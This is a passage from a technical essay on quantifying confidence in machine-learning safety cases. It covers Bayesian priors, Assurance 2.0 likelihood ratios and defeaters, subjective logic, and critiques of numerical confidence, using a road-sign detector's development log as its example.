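Nearly all the confidence, however, comes from θ. With θ = 0.95, the reviewer was at least 95% sure before any test that the system would survive. If θ is 0.5, the guarantee falls from 96% to about 60%. Bloomfield and Rushby get their high θ from a near-complete understanding of how a conventional system works, which nobody has for a neural network. A log with a ratio of 5 would raise θ from 0.5 to only 0.83, and reaching 0.95 would take a ratio of 19.

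No reviewer could believe that a road-sign detector has no faults, but the same reasoning works with a weaker belief. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁴, and wants to be confident that it is at most 10⁻². In the worst case, half the probability is at 10⁻⁴ and the other half is just above 10⁻². These are the two rates in the worked example, so after 300 tests without failure the reviewer can be at least 95% confident that the rate is at most 10⁻², however the probability is spread.

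If the reviewer wants confidence in 10⁻⁴ itself, the worst case puts the second half of the probability just above 10⁻⁴. The two rates are then practically the same, so no number of passed tests can raise the guaranteed confidence above 50%. To raise it, the reviewer would need a stronger starting belief, for example that a rate just above 10⁻⁴ is unlikely, and process evidence or some other source to justify that belief.

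### Confirmation measures and defeaters

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing and judging safety cases, requires two steps for each piece of evidence. The first uses the evidence to support a claim about what engineers measured, such as "validation loss stopped falling after ten passes". The second connects that claim to one that is useful for safety, such as "the detector has not overfitted". The sample log entries in AMLAS often leave out the second step.

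To judge the second step, the engineers estimate how probable the measured result would be if the useful claim were true and how probable it would be if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, suggest Good's measure, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. It is zero when the result is equally probable in both cases. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes a minimum score that each piece of evidence must reach before anyone relies on it.

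An example in the 2025 paper shows why the ratio is worth calculating separately from the final confidence. Engineers test a program against an oracle, a separate source of correct answers. In the model, a correct program passes with probability 98.5% and an incorrect one with probability 33%, so a pass has a ratio of only 3. The engineers can still be 99.5% confident in a program that passes, mainly because the assumptions made it 98.5% likely to be correct before testing. Someone who saw only the final figure could easily think that the tests were strong.

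The engineers then add a check, before testing, that the specification is clear enough to test against. This makes the oracle more likely to be right, so an incorrect program now passes with probability 13%, and the ratio of a pass rises to about 7.5. For a road-sign detector, the corresponding check would be to have a second person label a sample of the test images.

Assurance 2.0 relies less on these numbers than on defeaters, which are reasons why a claim or an argument might be wrong. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds:

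- A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the claim. A score of 0.85 in fog, for instance, rebuts the claim that the detector reaches 0.90.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim. If the team trained the detector on other frames of the test signs, a score of 0.92 no longer supports the claim, though the claim could still be true.

Engineers write down the doubts they can think of, called defeaters, and try to eliminate each one. Any that remain must be too small to change the decision. In this method, confidence depends on how many doubts the engineers have dealt with and how serious those doubts were, so a long log doesn't help if it leaves out the important ones.

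Counting defeaters does not produce a probability. A team that has dealt with three of five should not be 60% confident, because one of the other two may be fatal to the argument. The count also leaves out any defeaters the team didn't think of. The SMIRK team could have removed every doubt on its list and still missed the road worker if nobody had thought to ask about his clothes.

### Subjective logic

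Engineers can use subjective logic to combine a test result with doubts about the test. They describe each piece of evidence by three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After r passes and s failures, these are

- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

The best estimate of the pass rate is the belief plus a share of the uncertainty. This share, called the base rate, is usually one half. To allow for doubts about the test, engineers choose a level of trust t between 0 and 1, multiply belief and disbelief by t, and move the remainder into uncertainty.

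In *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton (2024) assessed a traffic-sign classifier that found 470 of 480 construction signs, or 98%. Based on the number of images alone, the 95% interval was 95.6% to 99.1%. They then reduced their trust because of small errors in the model's calibration, which widened the interval to 94% to 99.4%. They concluded that a safety argument should assume at most 94%. When they also assumed that the data covered only 90% of the listed combinations of road conditions, the lower end fell to 70%.

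Calibration probably should not matter here. An overconfident classifier has still found 470 of the 480 signs if the labels are right. Subjective logic can calculate the effect of a doubt, but an engineer has to establish separately that the doubt is relevant to the result.

Doubts about labels should affect the weight given to a development record. *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (Burton, Herd and Zacchi, 2024) uses subjective logic to combine opinions about a model with opinions about the evidence for it. In an invented example, a model passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, or 99.5%, against a target of 98%. With so many tests, sampling error is less than a tenth of a percentage point. The engineers then trust the results slightly less, because some labels may be wrong and the tests may not represent real use. The estimate falls to 98.76%, which still meets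 the target, but the lower end of the 95% interval falls to about 96%, which is below it.

The formulas show how such a small change can alter the verdict. A trust of about 98.5% lowers 99.5% to 98.76% and raises the uncertainty from 0.00005 to 0.015, the level that would remain after only about 130 tests. Running another 40,000 tests with the same labels would make almost no difference, because the doubt is about the tests themselves.

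Evidence about how a team made its tests can therefore lower confidence as well as raise it. If a second person had checked the labels and found them nearly perfect, engineers could have trusted the tests more and moved the estimate back towards 99.5%. They could not have moved it above 99.5%, because even a perfect record of how the tests were made is not evidence that the model performs better than its test results.

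The drop in the estimate also depends on the base rate. With a base rate of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the same loss of trust would lower the estimate to about 99.4%. Neither figure comes from a measurement. Herd and Burton accept that researchers still need to check how well these calculations capture the real uncertainty in a result.

### Objections to putting numbers on confidence

All three methods need numbers that someone has to supply. Conservative Bayesian inference needs a starting belief, Assurance 2.0 needs the probability of the evidence if the claim is false, and subjective logic needs a level of trust. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) points out that such methods depend on reliable confidence values and are therefore themselves subject to uncertainty and judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the numbers in their testing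 example as "plucked from the air". To show how a calculation can make a guess look like a measurement, they give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose managers relied on low numerical estimates of risk although engineers had serious doubts about its seals in cold weather.

Words can mislead too. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion, and that this contributed to its failure. They recommend trying different numbers to see which assumptions affect the answer.

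A reviewer can assess a log without knowing its ratio. In the second case of the worked example, the odds after 300 tests are 1.35 to 1. To reach 95% confidence, or 19 to 1, the log would need a ratio of about 14, meaning that a team with a good detector would be 14 times as likely to produce it as a team with a bad one. The reviewer only has to decide whether the log meets that threshold. A log that consists mostly of reasons plainly does not, so the team needs about 2,700 more tests.

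#### Evidence that is not independent

Two log entries that each have a likelihood ratio of 5 have a combined ratio of 25 only if they are independent once the reviewer knows whether the detector is good. If the second entry follows from the first, the combined ratio is still 5, and a reviewer who started from even odds should be 83% confident that the detector is good, not 96%. The log and the tests can overlap in the same way. A good validation score in the log makes a good internal test score likely, so a reviewer who counts both in full is counting much of the same evidence twice.

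Bloomfield and Rushby take three subclaims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%, and show that confidence in the claim above them can range from 55% to 99.7%, depending on the assumptions. Suppose these are a reviewer's figures for G4.5, G4.6 and G4.7, which support claim G4.3 that the development approach is sufficient. If G4.3 needs all three to be true, confidence in it is 61% when they are independent, and could be anywhere from 55% to 80% when they are not. The 99.7% applies only if each claim would be enough on its own to support G4.3 and the three fail independently. That would be hard to defend, because one team wrote one log to support them all.

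Allowing for doubts about independence can also give odd results. In another example from Bloomfield and Rushby, testing gives 95% confidence in a claim and an automatic analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby are only 90% sure of the independence, so they multiply the two figures and get 89.5%, which is less than the tests gave alone. This calculation counts no confidence from the case where independence fails, although the tests would still justify 95% there. The 89.5% is therefore better treated as a cautious minimum than as an estimate.

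#### Graydon and Holloway's critique

In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed 12 methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. They showed that the methods could give implausible results, and they wanted much better evidence that the methods work before anyone used them to approve a critical system. Supporters of a method had usually offered an example where it gave a sensible answer, which doesn't show that it will do so in other cases.

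A weighted average can hide a serious gap in a safety argument. Suppose the argument covers 100 equally important hazards. The team is 99% confident that it has controlled each of the first 99 and has done nothing about the last. The weighted average gives 98% confidence in the whole argument, and a reviewer who sees only that figure would miss the unaddressed hazard.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the critique's counterexamples don't apply to their new method. They calculate confidence only after checking that the argument is logically sound and that every subclaim has adequate support. An argument with the uncontrolled hazard would fail that check, so nobody would calculate the 98%. This answers the example, but the protection comes mostly from the logical check rather than the confidence calculation. The larger demand remains unmet, because nobody has compared the calculated figures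 with how often the systems turned out to be safe.

Practitioners seem to share the doubts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports significant scepticism among them about whether a whole safety case can be given a reliable absolute probability. In one study of 19 practitioners, at most two named Assurance 2.0 as a way to gain confidence. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues also expected engineers to deal with most doubts qualitatively, and in 2021 they still considered calculating confidence a research topic.

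The likelihood ratio is useful even to someone who accepts all these objections, because a reviewer can apply it without assigning numbers. For each entry, the reviewer asks whether a team with a bad detector would probably have written the same thing.

### Applying the test to the three claims

The entry "others have used YOLO in self-driving cars" for G4.5, the type of model, fails this test. It was true before the team trained anything, so a team whose YOLO detector turned out badly could have written it too. A comparison with other types of detector, given equal tuning time and tested in fog, carries more weight because YOLO could have done worse than the others. If the team discovered that the earlier cars drove only in daylight, that would undercut the precedent. YOLO might still be suitable for fog, but the precedent would no longer be a reason to think so.

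A guarantee from the architecture is an exception. If every weight in a braking-distance network is non-negative, the predicted distance cannot fall as speed rises. A network without that property could not have produced this evidence, so the ratio for this property is very large, though the proof belongs with verification.

For G4.6, the hyperparameters, the log would contain the same reasons whichever random seed the team had used. Those reasons have a ratio of exactly 1 between a good model and a bad one from the same recipe. They can help a reviewer only to judge the recipe, and most teams could justify a poor recipe equally well. Scores from many models trained with the recipe weigh more. Several discoveries would undercut those scores:

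- The developers left out failed runs.
- They measured the spread only on clear images.
- They changed the training data or the software before they trained the final detector.

G4.7, the development process, covers the most varied entries. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, would judge a precaution during development by how effectively it suppresses a cause of failure. By that standard, a record of adding artificial scratches to the training images carries little weight until the team compares detectors trained with and without the scratches on photographs taken through a scratched lens. The comparison would be weaker if the scratches in the photographs were much finer than those on the camera lenses of real cars.

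Entries about how the team divided its data and checked its scoring program also fit under G4.7. They have almost no weight by themselves, because a team with a bad detector can still divide its data well. They matter because they affect the weight of the internal test, whose ratio can fall from 20 down to 1 if data leaked between the sets. A reviewer who weighed the log separately from the test results would underrate its most useful entries.

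All three claims share a defeater. If the reviewer finds that the developers wrote the log after choosing the model, the stated reasons under all three lose most of their weight. Suppose the reviewer had given the three sets of entries ratios of 2, 3 and 2, and multiplied them to get a combined ratio of 12. If the entries were mostly reasons, that ratio should fall close to 1 after this finding.
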